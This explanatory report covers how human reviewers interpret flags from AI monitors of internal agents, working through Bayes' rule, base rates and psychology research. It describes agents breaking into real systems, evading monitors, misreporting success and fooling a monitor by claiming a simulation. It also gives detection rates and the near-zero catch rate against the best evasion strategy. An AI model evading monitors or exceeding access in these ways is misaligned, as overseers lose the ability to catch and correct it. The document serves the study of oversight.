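# Helping human reviewers interpret flags from AI monitoring systems

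## What a monitor's flag is and how much it says

AI companies use AI agents on their own projects. An agent is a language model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line, a code repository or a web browser. Staff couldn't read everything the agents do, so the companies run automated monitors, usually other AI models, that read the agents' activity and flag what looks suspicious for people to review. A flag means only that a record of an agent's activity may contain the behaviour the monitor looks for. How likely the record is to contain it depends partly on how good the monitor is and partly on how common the behaviour is. When serious misbehaviour is very rare, nearly all flags are on harmless work, even with a good monitor. Doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease have faced the same problem for decades, as have people who work with alarms and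 security scanners. Most of what researchers know about how people cope with it comes from those fields.

Monitoring of this kind is part of AI control, a set of safety measures meant to prevent harm even if an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists two typical techniques, monitoring the system with other AI models and restricting what it can do. The institute expects people to stay involved because a company will want a person to confirm a flag before taking costly action on it.

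### From transcript to decision

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests and leaves it running for two hours. The transcript of that session records the instructions the agent received, the reasoning and code it wrote, and the commands it ran. A monitor reads the transcript, whole or in pieces, and flags it because the agent switched off a security check. The flag then goes to a filter, another automated stage that removes common kinds of false alarm. If the engineer had told the agent to switch the check off, the filter might discard the flag. Flags that pass the filter go to a reviewer for triage, which means deciding which ones to dismiss, read closely or escalate, and in what order. Escalating a flag passes the case on for full investigation or action.

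All this happens offline, after the agent has acted, as *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains. A flag comes too late to stop the action that triggered it, but it may come in time to undo the damage or stop the next attempt. GovAI, the AI governance research organisation behind the paper, knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

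Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its monitoring arrangement in a Risk Report of August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that document, describes two monitors that read the company's internal traffic. One, Claude Opus 4.6, sees only the agent's completions (its output at each step, including the reasoning it writes before acting). The other, Claude Opus 4.8, also sees the prompts. A filter then removes false positives, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (in effect, transcripts of an agent's run of steps) by hand each week.

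The monitors read only part of the traffic. The completion-only monitor covers all completions with written-out reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools). Elsewhere, it covers 5% of such completions if they show signs of tool use. The prompt-reading monitor samples 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest. The more steps an attack takes, the more likely the monitor is to read at least one of them. If an attack takes ten steps and each is sampled independently, that chance is 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's decision to raise its misalignment risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*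 (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

According to Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, a filter discards 95% of the flags raised by the prompt-reading monitor. Software then summarizes the remaining records one by one, summarizes those summaries, and gives a researcher about 30 transcript summaries a week. Anthropic has also used this technique, called hierarchical summarization, to find customers who misuse Claude's ability to operate a computer. There too, reviewers have to confirm a violation before the company acts on it.

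A researcher who finds something strange reports it on Anthropic's internal Slack, and staff weigh how much effort it deserves. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. An investigation may lead them to reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions, patch the security or the monitor, and change how they train later models. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model.

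### Four outcomes and four rates

Checking a transcript for a target behaviour has four possible outcomes. If the transcript contains the behaviour, a flag is a true positive and no flag is a false negative, or miss. If it does not, a flag is a false positive, or false alarm, and no flag is a true negative.

Take 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain an attack. The monitor flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless transcripts. Rounded to whole transcripts, the outcomes are these:

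| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| No flag | 1 | 989,990 | 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that contain the target behaviour, here 10 in 1,000,000. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, 9 of 10. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, 10,000 of 999,990. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flags that are real cases, 9 of 10,009, or about 0.09%. Machine-learning researchers usually call it precision.

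Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, the 9 flagged attacks. Sensitivity divides this by the number of attacks, while PPV divides it by the number of flags. A reviewer looking at a flag needs the PPV, which is the probability that a flag marks an attack. People who know only the sensitivity tend to guess far too high. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of these transcripts.

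The round figures of 90% and 1% are not far from what companies measure. They measure sensitivity on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that testers construct to contain harmful behaviour. In the April tests, Anthropic's prompt-reading monitor flagged every transcript in a synthetic set with dangerous or scheming behaviour. On a harder benchmark it flagged 87%, which fell to 63% when testers put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless material before the attack. The completion-only monitor flagged 72% of synthetic reasoning passages. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitors. The prompt-reading monitor flagged close to 0% of attacks that used the best strategy from this work. Sensitivity therefore depends on the attack. A figure of 90% describes the attacks in the test set, and would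 be far too high for an agent that knew and used the best strategy for evading the monitor.

The false positive rate is easier to estimate because harmless traffic is plentiful. Anthropic's completion-only monitor flagged 1.2% of internal traffic, and the prompt-reading monitor flagged about 1%. If attacks are very rare, they account for almost none of those flags, so the share of traffic flagged is close to the false positive rate. The two are not identical, because some of the flags are for lesser misbehaviour that a reviewer might well want to see.

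### Bayes' rule, in counts and in odds

The calculation in the table works for any numbers. Call the number of transcripts N, the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. There are then b × N real cases, of which the monitor flags s × b × N. There are (1 − b) × N harmless cases, of which it flags f × (1 − b) × N. The PPV is the real flags divided by all flags, and N cancels:

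PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, applied to a flag. With b = 0.00001, s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the numerator is 0.000009 and the denominator is about 0.010009, which gives 0.09% again.

The same rule has a shorter form in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not, so 10 attacks among 999,990 harmless transcripts are odds of 1 to 99,999. Dividing the real flags by the false ones gives:

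odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (s / f)

The likelihood ratio, s / f, measures how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a real case as a harmless one. Here it is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is real by 90, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 99,999 become 90 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,111.

The odds form is useful because it separates the monitor's quality from the rarity of the behaviour. A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence by most standards, but the flag in the example still leaves an attack very unlikely because the odds before the flag were only about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying those odds by 90 raises them to about 1 to 1,100.

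A better detector can produce flags that are weaker evidence of an attack. Anthropic at first had its prompt-reading monitor give a verdict without reasoning in writing, and later let it reason first. Both versions could see the agent's own reasoning. On 69 transcripts in which Mythos Preview had succeeded at a hidden side objective, the share flagged rose from 70% to 93%, while the share of internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. If those traffic figures stand in for the false positive rates, the likelihood ratio fell from about 233 to 93, though the comparison is rough because the two traffic figures come from different periods. The change was probably still right, since a later stage can remove a false alarm but can't recover a missed attack. But a reviewer who moved from the old monitor to the new one would have had reason to take each flag less seriously.

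### What the filter adds

Suppose a filter is then applied to the 10,009 flags and keeps 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. The reviewer receives about 108 transcripts, consisting of about 8 of the 9 attacks and 100 of the 10,000 harmless transcripts, for a PPV of about 7.5%. The filter multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, as the monitor did, so together they multiply the odds by 90 × 90 = 8,100, from 1:99,999 to roughly 1:12.

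The improvement is large. A person can review twelve or thirteen cases to find one attack, but nobody would read 1,112 transcripts for each one. However, about 2 of the 10 attacks never reach a person, because the monitor missed one and the filter dropped about one more. Of the cases that do reach a reviewer, 92 or 93 in every 100 are still harmless. Whether a 7.5% chance of an attack justifies action depends on the consequences of acting and of not acting, and the true base rate is hard to know.

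Multiplying the two factors is exact if engineers measured the filter's figures on transcripts that the monitor had already flagged. If they measured them on ordinary traffic, multiplying is right only if the two stages err independently. This means that the filter must be no more likely to misclassify a harmless transcript when the monitor has misclassified it, and the same must hold for attacks.

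For harmless transcripts this is often doubtful, because whatever triggered the monitor's flag is still there when the filter reads the transcript. An authorised test of the company's own defences, for example, looks like an attack to almost any reader. If the filter passes 1% of harmless transcripts in general but 10% of those the monitor wrongly flagged, 1,000 false flags survive instead of 100, and the PPV drops from 7.5% to 0.8%. If the filter passes every harmless transcript the monitor flagged, all 10,000 false flags survive. Shared errors on attacks matter much less. If each stage catches 90% of attacks in general, the two together catch between 80% and 90%, however their errors overlap.

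There is some evidence that AI monitors make similar judgements. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, compared the severity scores that various models gave and found that Anthropic's models in particular scored very similarly. It suggests combining monitors from different providers. However, agreement alone doesn't show that monitors share mistakes, which is the concern here, because two monitors that are both right also agree. A case from Anthropic's own tests is more relevant. The company checked whether its newer offline monitors, which read the agent's reasoning, would have caught an incident in which the model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. They would have missed it, because the agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Any later stage that relies on the same written reasoning could make the same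 mistake.

On the other hand, engineers can build a filter against the monitor's known errors. Anthropic's filter removes common sources of false positives and discards 95% of the monitor's actual flags, which is the kind of figure this calculation needs. To test whether it keeps real cases, Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, and four came through. If the example's filter also kept 80% of true flags and 5% of false ones, about 7 of the 507 remaining cases would be attacks, a PPV of 1.4%. Hierarchical summarization might then raise the PPV by removing more false flags, as long as it did not remove the attacks too. However, five transcripts is a very small test, and the 95% confidence interval for the true survival rate runs from about 28% to over 99%.

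Real cases have been lost at this stage. In two incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the filter surfaced neither, probably because it concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Reviewers can also miss real cases. In August, Anthropic reported that people had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed training environments in use for longer than they should have been. Those flags concerned the environments rather than agents' transcripts, but reviewers make the same kind of decision about both. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags.

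Safety depends on what share of attacks stay flagged through every stage, and companies publish little about this. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. The test with five transcripts provides a little of this information, but Anthropic ran no similar test for the filter behind its completion-only monitor. GovAI recommends that companies publish the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.

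### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

In the next table, only the base rate changes, and the monitor's errors are assumed to be independent of the filter's.

| Base rate | False flags per true flag, monitor alone | PPV, monitor alone | PPV, monitor and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 47.6% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 8.3% | 89.0% |
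| 1 in 10,000 | 111 | 0.9% | 44.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,111 | 0.09% | 7.5% |

Near the bottom of the table, each tenfold drop in the base rate cuts the monitor's PPV almost tenfold, while near the top the PPV hardly changes. People who have used a test only where the condition is common can therefore form an opinion of its flags that is accurate in that setting but quite wrong where the condition is rare.

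Which row applies depends on what counts as a real case. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, found that agents severely misrepresented their success or evaded monitors in about 2% of sessions each. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor in the example would have a PPV of about 65%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to gain illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It gives the same upper limit for misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5.1. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published tests of Mythos Preview, lists unauthorised data transfers at under 0.0002% of completions, or 1 in 500,000.

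OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming. These rates are not quite comparable with one another, because some count sessions and others count single completions, and a session can contain hundreds of completions. They also leave out whatever the monitors missed. Still, the deliberate attacks of most concern in AI control seem to belong at or below the bottom row of the table, and the more common kinds of rule-bending higher up.

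Benchmarks for monitors usually sit in the top row. AutoMonitor-Bench, published in 2026, pairs examples of misbehaviour with harmless ones, so half of its cases are real misbehaviour. This is a sensible way to test whether a monitor can tell the two apart, since a realistic mixture would need 100,000 transcripts to supply one attack. But precision on such a benchmark is the PPV at a base rate of 1 in 2. The same monitor from the example would score 98.9% there and 0.09% in a deployment where 1 transcript in 100,000 contains an attack. Its sensitivity and false positive rate may carry over if the benchmark's cases resemble the real ones. Anyone who has those two rates can work out the PPV for whatever base rate they think plausible, which they can't do from the precision figure by itself.

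Even the false positive rate carries over only to a limited extent, because a small benchmark cannot measure a very low one. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A monitor that makes no mistakes on a benchmark with 1,500 harmless cases could therefore have a false positive rate as high as about 0.2%. At that rate, if attacks are 1 in 100,000, even a monitor with perfect sensitivity has a PPV of about 0.5%, or about 200 false alarms for every real case.

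### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this difficulty long before there were AI agents to monitor. An intrusion detection system reads a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to these systems. Its example is a hypothetical site that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000, therefore contain traces of an intrusion.

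Axelsson then asked how low the false alarm rate would have to be. With perfect sensitivity and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of alarms are real. If sensitivity falls to 70% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the figure drops only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate does far more harm. At the 1% rate used in the running example, the site would get about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 500 would be real even if the detector missed no intrusions. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

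The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors, but his assumptions fit less exactly. The two intrusions a day were a guess about one kind of site, and an AI company does not know how often its agents attempt anything comparable. His point about false alarms also concerns how likely an alarm is to be real once it sounds. A company that worries most about attacks it never detects has reason to care about sensitivity as well. It can address both concerns with two automated stages, using a monitor that misses little and a filter that removes most of what the monitor wrongly flags.

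### A search through 481 million transcripts

In 2026 Anthropic searched for rare cases on a much larger scale. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, disclosed in July, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set with internet access that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident.

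Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

One incident can produce several transcripts. The incident with the model Claude Opus 4.7 consisted of four runs of one evaluation, all of which attacked the same target, while each of the other incidents was a single run. Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a run can leave several transcripts if the agent hands parts of its task to subagents. The same question of what to count arises with Axelsson's intrusions, which have ten log records each. The simplest assumption is that each run left one transcript.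 The base rate was then 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, and a flag from the initial scan had about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of belonging to one of the incidents. Counting incidents instead of runs lowers that chance to about 1 in 2.3 million.

The scan was reasonable for its purpose, which was to find internet access rather than attacks. Most of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged probably did contain an address of some kind. But because it flagged 1.9% of all transcripts, a flag could multiply the odds that a transcript was relevant by 52 at most, even if the scan caught every relevant one. Claude's review had to do the rest of the filtering. To leave people with no more than 100 false alarms out of 9.2 million, it could wrongly pass on only about 1 harmless transcript in 92,000, which is close to the rate Axelsson had asked of intrusion detectors.

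It is harder to establish how many real cases such a search misses. The search found the four known incidents again, but this is only a modestly good sign because the company already knew what those incidents looked like. The fourth was originally missed because its transcripts were not among those searched, so a more sensitive monitor would not have found it.

Human reviewers will mostly see harmless transcripts, however good the automated stages become. UK AISI lists this as a problem it wants researched. It notes that an auditor in a control protocol may by default see a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", and that it is hard to stay attentive when the task is to catch rare failures. Auditors may also be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing. The institute calls for trials with human auditors to find cheap, effective procedures, studies of the benefits and risks of giving auditors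 AI tools, and ways to measure and reduce the biases that such lopsided data produces in auditors.

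## Base-rate neglect: overestimating a positive result

A reviewer who opens one of the 108 transcripts that got past both the monitor and the filter has about a 7.5% chance of finding an attack. In fifty years of research, psychologists have usually found that people greatly overestimate chances like this one. One cause is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive result. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, described it as letting indicators dominate base rates. An indicator is evidence about the particular case, such as a test result or a flag.

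### A definition, and two errors that look like it

The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the definition more exact. People who neglect the base rate change their answer too little when the base rate changes. One way to write this is:

judged odds = (odds before the flag)^w × (s / f)

With w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With w = 0, the person ignores the base rate and answers as if real and harmless cases were equally common. Values in between represent partial neglect. For the monitor in the running example, w = 0 gives odds of 90 to 1, or a probability of 98.9%, when the right answer is 0.09%.

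Two other mistakes lead to similar answers. Some people confuse sensitivity with PPV. They hear that the monitor catches 90% of attacks and conclude that a flag is 90% likely to mark an attack. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage, 2015) lists the names psychologists use for this mistake, including the inverse fallacy and the conversion error. Other people assume the test makes no false alarms and so treat every positive as certain. If that assumption were true, they would be right to disregard the base rate, because with f = 0 the PPV is 100% however rare the condition is.

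Changing the false positive rate can show which of these errors a reviewer is making. If the rate rose from 1% to 30%, someone who neglected only the base rate would lower their estimate from 98.9% to 75%, while someone who confused sensitivity with PPV would still answer 90%. The difference matters for training because reminding reviewers that attacks are rare will do little for one who thinks the filter has removed every false alarm.

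### The founding experiments

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, ran the first controlled experiments on base-rate neglect. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

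Whatever likelihood ratio people assigned to Jack's description, their odds that he was an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high with 70 engineers in the group as with 30, because (70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44. The average answers were 50% with 30 engineers and 55% with 70. In the formula above, that corresponds to a w of about 0.12, so participants gave the base rate roughly an eighth of its proper weight. (This is approximate because it treats group averages as one person's answers.) A reviewer who gave the base rate the same weight would still be about 96% sure that a flag from the monitor marked an attack.

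The participants could use a base rate when they had nothing else. Asked about a man drawn at random, with no description, the two groups answered 30% and 70%. But for Dick, whose description fitted both professions equally well, the median answer was 50% in both groups, so even an uninformative description displaced the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to representativeness, meaning that people judge by how closely a case resembles their picture of an engineer. That resemblance doesn't depend on how many engineers there are. The same thing could easily happen with transcripts, because an agent that switches off a security check looks like an attacker however rare attackers are.

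People neglected the base rate even when they doubted the evidence. In another of their experiments, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction. More than 95% thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. The same 114 students expected sketches of this kind to lead to a correct guess only 23% of the time.

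Doctors make similar errors with test results. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reprints a question that Casscells and colleagues put to a group of physicians in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. The question is how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. If the test catches every case, the answer is about 2%, because 1,000 people yield one true positive and about 50 false ones. Only 18% of the physicians got this right, while 45% said 95%. *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (Greenspun, 2015) reports that in a similar survey, published by Manrai and colleagues in 2014, 14 of 61 respondents gave the right answer and 27 said 95%.

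The best-known medical example comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), a study of how physicians use mammograms (breast X-rays) when deciding on a biopsy. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) presents the problem in rounded numbers. One per cent of women without symptoms have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, along with 99 of the 990 without. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 107 chance of having cancer, or 7.5%, which is almost exactly the share of correct flags in the reviewer's queue in the running example. Of 100 physicians, 95 estimated that chance at between 70% and 80%.

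Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*, calls Eddy's study informal, so the exact count of 95 may not mean much. In more systematic experiments, he and Hoffrage found that German doctors most often answered 90%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 90%. Patients with the same result could therefore hear very different estimates from different doctors.

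Bar-Hillel found the same pattern outside medicine. Most of her participants were taking the Hebrew University's entrance exams, so they had good reason to try hard. In one problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run was Green. Out of 100 cabs, this witness would correctly call 12 Green and wrongly call 17 Blue ones Green, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. Participants' median answer was 80%. In another problem, suicide is three times as common among single young adults as among married ones, and 80% of young adults are married. Participants estimated how many of 100 suicides in this group were of single people. The correct answer is 43, but the median estimate was 75.

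Psychologists often cite such results as evidence of base-rate neglect, but some of these results could also come from confusing sensitivity with PPV. The table shows the answer each error would produce.

| Problem | Right answer | Complete neglect of the base rate | Sensitivity taken for PPV | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease (Casscells) | 2% | 95% | no sensitivity given | 95% |
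| Mammogram (Eddy) | 7.5% | 89% | 80% | 70–80% |
| Cab | 41% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Suicide rates | 43% | 75% | no sensitivity given | 75% |

Mistaking the test's sensitivity for the chance that a positive is correct explains the answers to the mammogram problem better than base-rate neglect does. The cab problem can't distinguish the two explanations. The suicide problem is better evidence of neglect because it includes no sensitivity to misread. Even the 95% answer to the rare-disease problem is ambiguous, since someone who took a 5% false positive rate to mean that 5% of positives are false would give the same answer.

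Few people solve these problems when the numbers are percentages. Hoffrage and Koller put the usual success rate at 15% to 20%, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) reports 10% for clinicians. Success rises to around half when researchers state the same information as counts.

### What HIV counsellors told a low-risk client

Word problems may not show what professionals do at work. For *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998) sent one of their team to 20 German public health centres as a client with no known risk factors, to ask counsellors what a positive HIV test would mean for him. The team estimated that about 1 in 10,000 such men was infected and that the full test procedure gave about 1 false positive per 10,000 uninfected men, so about half of all positives in this group would be false. Of the 18 counsellors who answered,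 10 said a positive result would make it absolutely certain that he was infected, and another 5 put the probability at 99.9% or higher.

Most of this looks like the other two errors. Eight counsellors gave the same figure for the PPV as for the sensitivity. Another five reasoned that repeat testing removes all false positives, so a positive result must be certain. One physician told the client that about 1 in 1,000 men like him had HIV and that the sensitivity, the specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) and the PPV were all 99.9%. These figures contradict each other, because among 1,000 men they imply one true positive and one false positive, which would make the PPV 50%. The physician gave a base rate but didn't use it to work out what a positive result meant.

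Reviewers could easily believe the same of a filter that rechecks a monitor's flags, even though the filter and the monitor can make the same mistakes. Repeated HIV tests can also make the same mistake each time. One counsellor pointed out that other antibodies can trigger the test however often a laboratory repeats it. This counsellor was also the only one to explain why false positives matter more for low-risk clients.

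*What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance* (Prinz, Feufel and colleagues, 2015) repeated the study at 32 centres about 16 years later. The original researchers had sent their results and some guidelines to every counselling centre in the country. Even so, 16 of the 30 counsellors who answered denied that false positives occur, 18 called a positive result certain, and only one gave the right PPV. "Certain" was much closer to the truth than before, but only because better tests had raised the PPV to about 96%.

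### Do word problems measure neglect?

Johnson and Tubau describe an objection that the word problems may have little to do with revising a belief. Participants receive all the figures at once and have no earlier opinion to revise, so a low score might only reflect poor reading or arithmetic. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, tested the effect of wording in seven experiments with 4,909 adults, using medical screening problems that they had reworded to make clear which group each number described. The clearer wording consistently produced more right answers to problems that used counts, and counts led to more right answers than probabilities only when the wording was clear. They also cite one study in which almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples, and another in which no midwife solved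 a problem about screening for Down syndrome.

But in many of these problems the answers cluster on one wrong number, while poor arithmetic alone would tend to scatter them. Researchers gave variations of the cab problem to about 350 people, changing the order of the information, the colours and the percentages. According to Bar-Hillel, the most common answer always matched the witness's accuracy. In an experiment by Lyon and Slovic that required no calculation, participants chose between written arguments that only the base rate was relevant, that only the witness was, or that both were. Half chose the argument for the witness alone. Dick's case needed no arithmetic either, since the right answer was the percentage that participants had just read.

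The objection is still a good reason not to treat an 80% or 90% failure rate as the rate of base-rate neglect. Some failures are slips, and some people err in the opposite direction by giving the base rate as their answer. In the running example, they would put the chance that a flag marks an attack at 0.001%, which is far too low.

Bar-Hillel argues that people leave base rates out because they seem irrelevant. The mix of cabs in a city doesn't feel like information about one particular cab. She rewrote the problem with two motors in a pumping station, one of which had caused 85% of past breakdowns, and a device that picked out the faulty motor four times in five. The numbers were the same, but a history of breakdowns looks like a fact about the motor, and the median answer was 40%, almost exactly right. Not all five versions of this kind worked as well, and their medians ranged from 38%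 to 75%.

Explaining what causes false alarms may also help people interpret a positive result. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage cite an experiment in which mentioning that a harmless cyst can cause a positive mammogram raised the share of right answers from about 25% to 45%. Sirota and colleagues describe the evidence that such explanations help as somewhat mixed. Still, a company could easily try telling reviewers what usually causes its false flags, as well as how many there are.

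People also use base rates better when they learn them from experience. According to Sirota and colleagues, participants who see cases one at a time and receive feedback tend to estimate probabilities well, while those who read a statistical summary often make large errors. A new reviewer starts with the summary, but after some months has seen hundreds of flags and may know roughly how many were real without using Bayes' rule. This depends on the reviewer finding out which flags were real, and on real ones turning up often enough. If the filter shares some of the monitor's mistakes and the PPV is 0.8%, a reviewer who reads 50 cases has about a two in three chance of seeing no attack.

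### Which base rate?

Koehler (1996) argued in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates, to a degree that depends on the task. Kahneman and Tversky's data partly support him, because the small difference between 50% and 55% was statistically significant. But giving base rates an eighth of their proper weight is far too little when attacks are as rare as 1 in 100,000.

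Koehler's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. In a typical experiment, the researchers supply a base rate that is correct by definition. He objected to researchers who apply Bayes' rule without checking its assumptions or asking what the decision maker wants to achieve. AI monitoring has the same difficulty, since published rates of misbehaviour vary widely with what counts as a real case, and a rate measured last year may not apply to this year's model. A reviewer may well have good reasons to doubt that attacks occur in 1 in 100,000 transcripts.

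But doubt about the figure doesn't justify ignoring it. In the running example, the monitor and filter together multiply the odds by 8,100. A queued transcript would be 99% likely to contain an attack only if about 1 in 83 transcripts contained one before any flagging. A reviewer who feels 99% sure because of the flag alone is in effect assuming a base rate at least that high.

### A reviewer with 108 transcripts

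Suppose a new reviewer knows that the monitor and the filter each pass on 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless transcripts. If the reviewer ignores the base rate completely, each queued transcript seems 99.99% likely to be an attack. A reviewer who mistakes sensitivity for PPV uses 81%, the share of attacks that pass both stages, and expects about 87 attacks in a queue that contains about 8.

Unlike the physicians in Eddy's study, a reviewer can go on to read the case. That should help, but a bad initial estimate also affects what the reviewer concludes from reading. If the transcript contains a detail that is ten times as likely in an attack as in harmless work, the chance of an attack rises from the correct 7.5% to about 45%, but a reviewer who started at 81% would put it at about 98%. Equally strong evidence that the work is harmless should bring the chance below 1%, but the reviewer who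 started at 81% would still put it at about 30%.

Such a reviewer is likely to escalate most of the queue. If a full investigation takes one person a day, the 100 harmless transcripts use up 100 working days, and some of the real attacks have to wait behind them. Investigators who reach a wrong conclusion might also undo an agent's good work, or change how they train the next model in order to suppress something an engineer had asked for. Escalating a case that is probably harmless can still be right, because a missed attack may be far worse than a wasted day, but whoever decides ought to know the real odds.

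Reviewers who have read about a monitor's accuracy but seen few of its flags are the most likely to overestimate the chance that a flag is a real attack. After months of false alarms, the same reviewers may trust flags too little and dismiss one of the 8 attacks along with the 100 harmless cases. Telling reviewers how rare attacks are should reduce the overestimate, but it could also make them quicker to dismiss a real attack.

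## Natural frequencies: giving the numbers as counts

A reviewer who knows that attacks are rare still has to combine that fact with how often the monitor flags attacks and how often it flags harmless transcripts. A company can do part of this calculation in advance by giving reviewers natural frequencies, which are counts from a group with the same mix of attacks and harmless transcripts as the real traffic. For example, it could tell them that out of 1,000,000 transcripts, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless transcripts. In most experiments, people solve problems of this kind more often with natural frequencies than with percentages, but many still get them wrong.

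### Three ways to write the same facts

The running example looks like this in three formats:

| Format | How common attacks are | Attacks flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 0.001% of transcripts | 90% | 1% |
| Normalised frequencies | 1 in 100,000 transcripts | 90 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Natural frequencies | 10 of 1,000,000 transcripts | 9 of those 10 | 10,000 of the other 999,990 |

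A normalised frequency is a percentage rewritten as a count out of a round number, such as "90 in 100 attacks" or "1 in 100 harmless transcripts". These two figures are each out of a separate hundred, so they don't show that harmless transcripts outnumber attacks by about 100,000 to 1.

With percentages or normalised frequencies, finding the PPV takes five steps. The reviewer subtracts the base rate from 1 to get the share of harmless transcripts, multiplies the base rate by the sensitivity, multiplies the harmless share by the false positive rate, adds the two products, and divides the first product by the sum. With natural frequencies, the reviewer does only the last two steps, because whoever prepared the counts has already done the first three. Here, 9 + 10,000 = 10,009, and 9 / 10,009 is about 0.09%.

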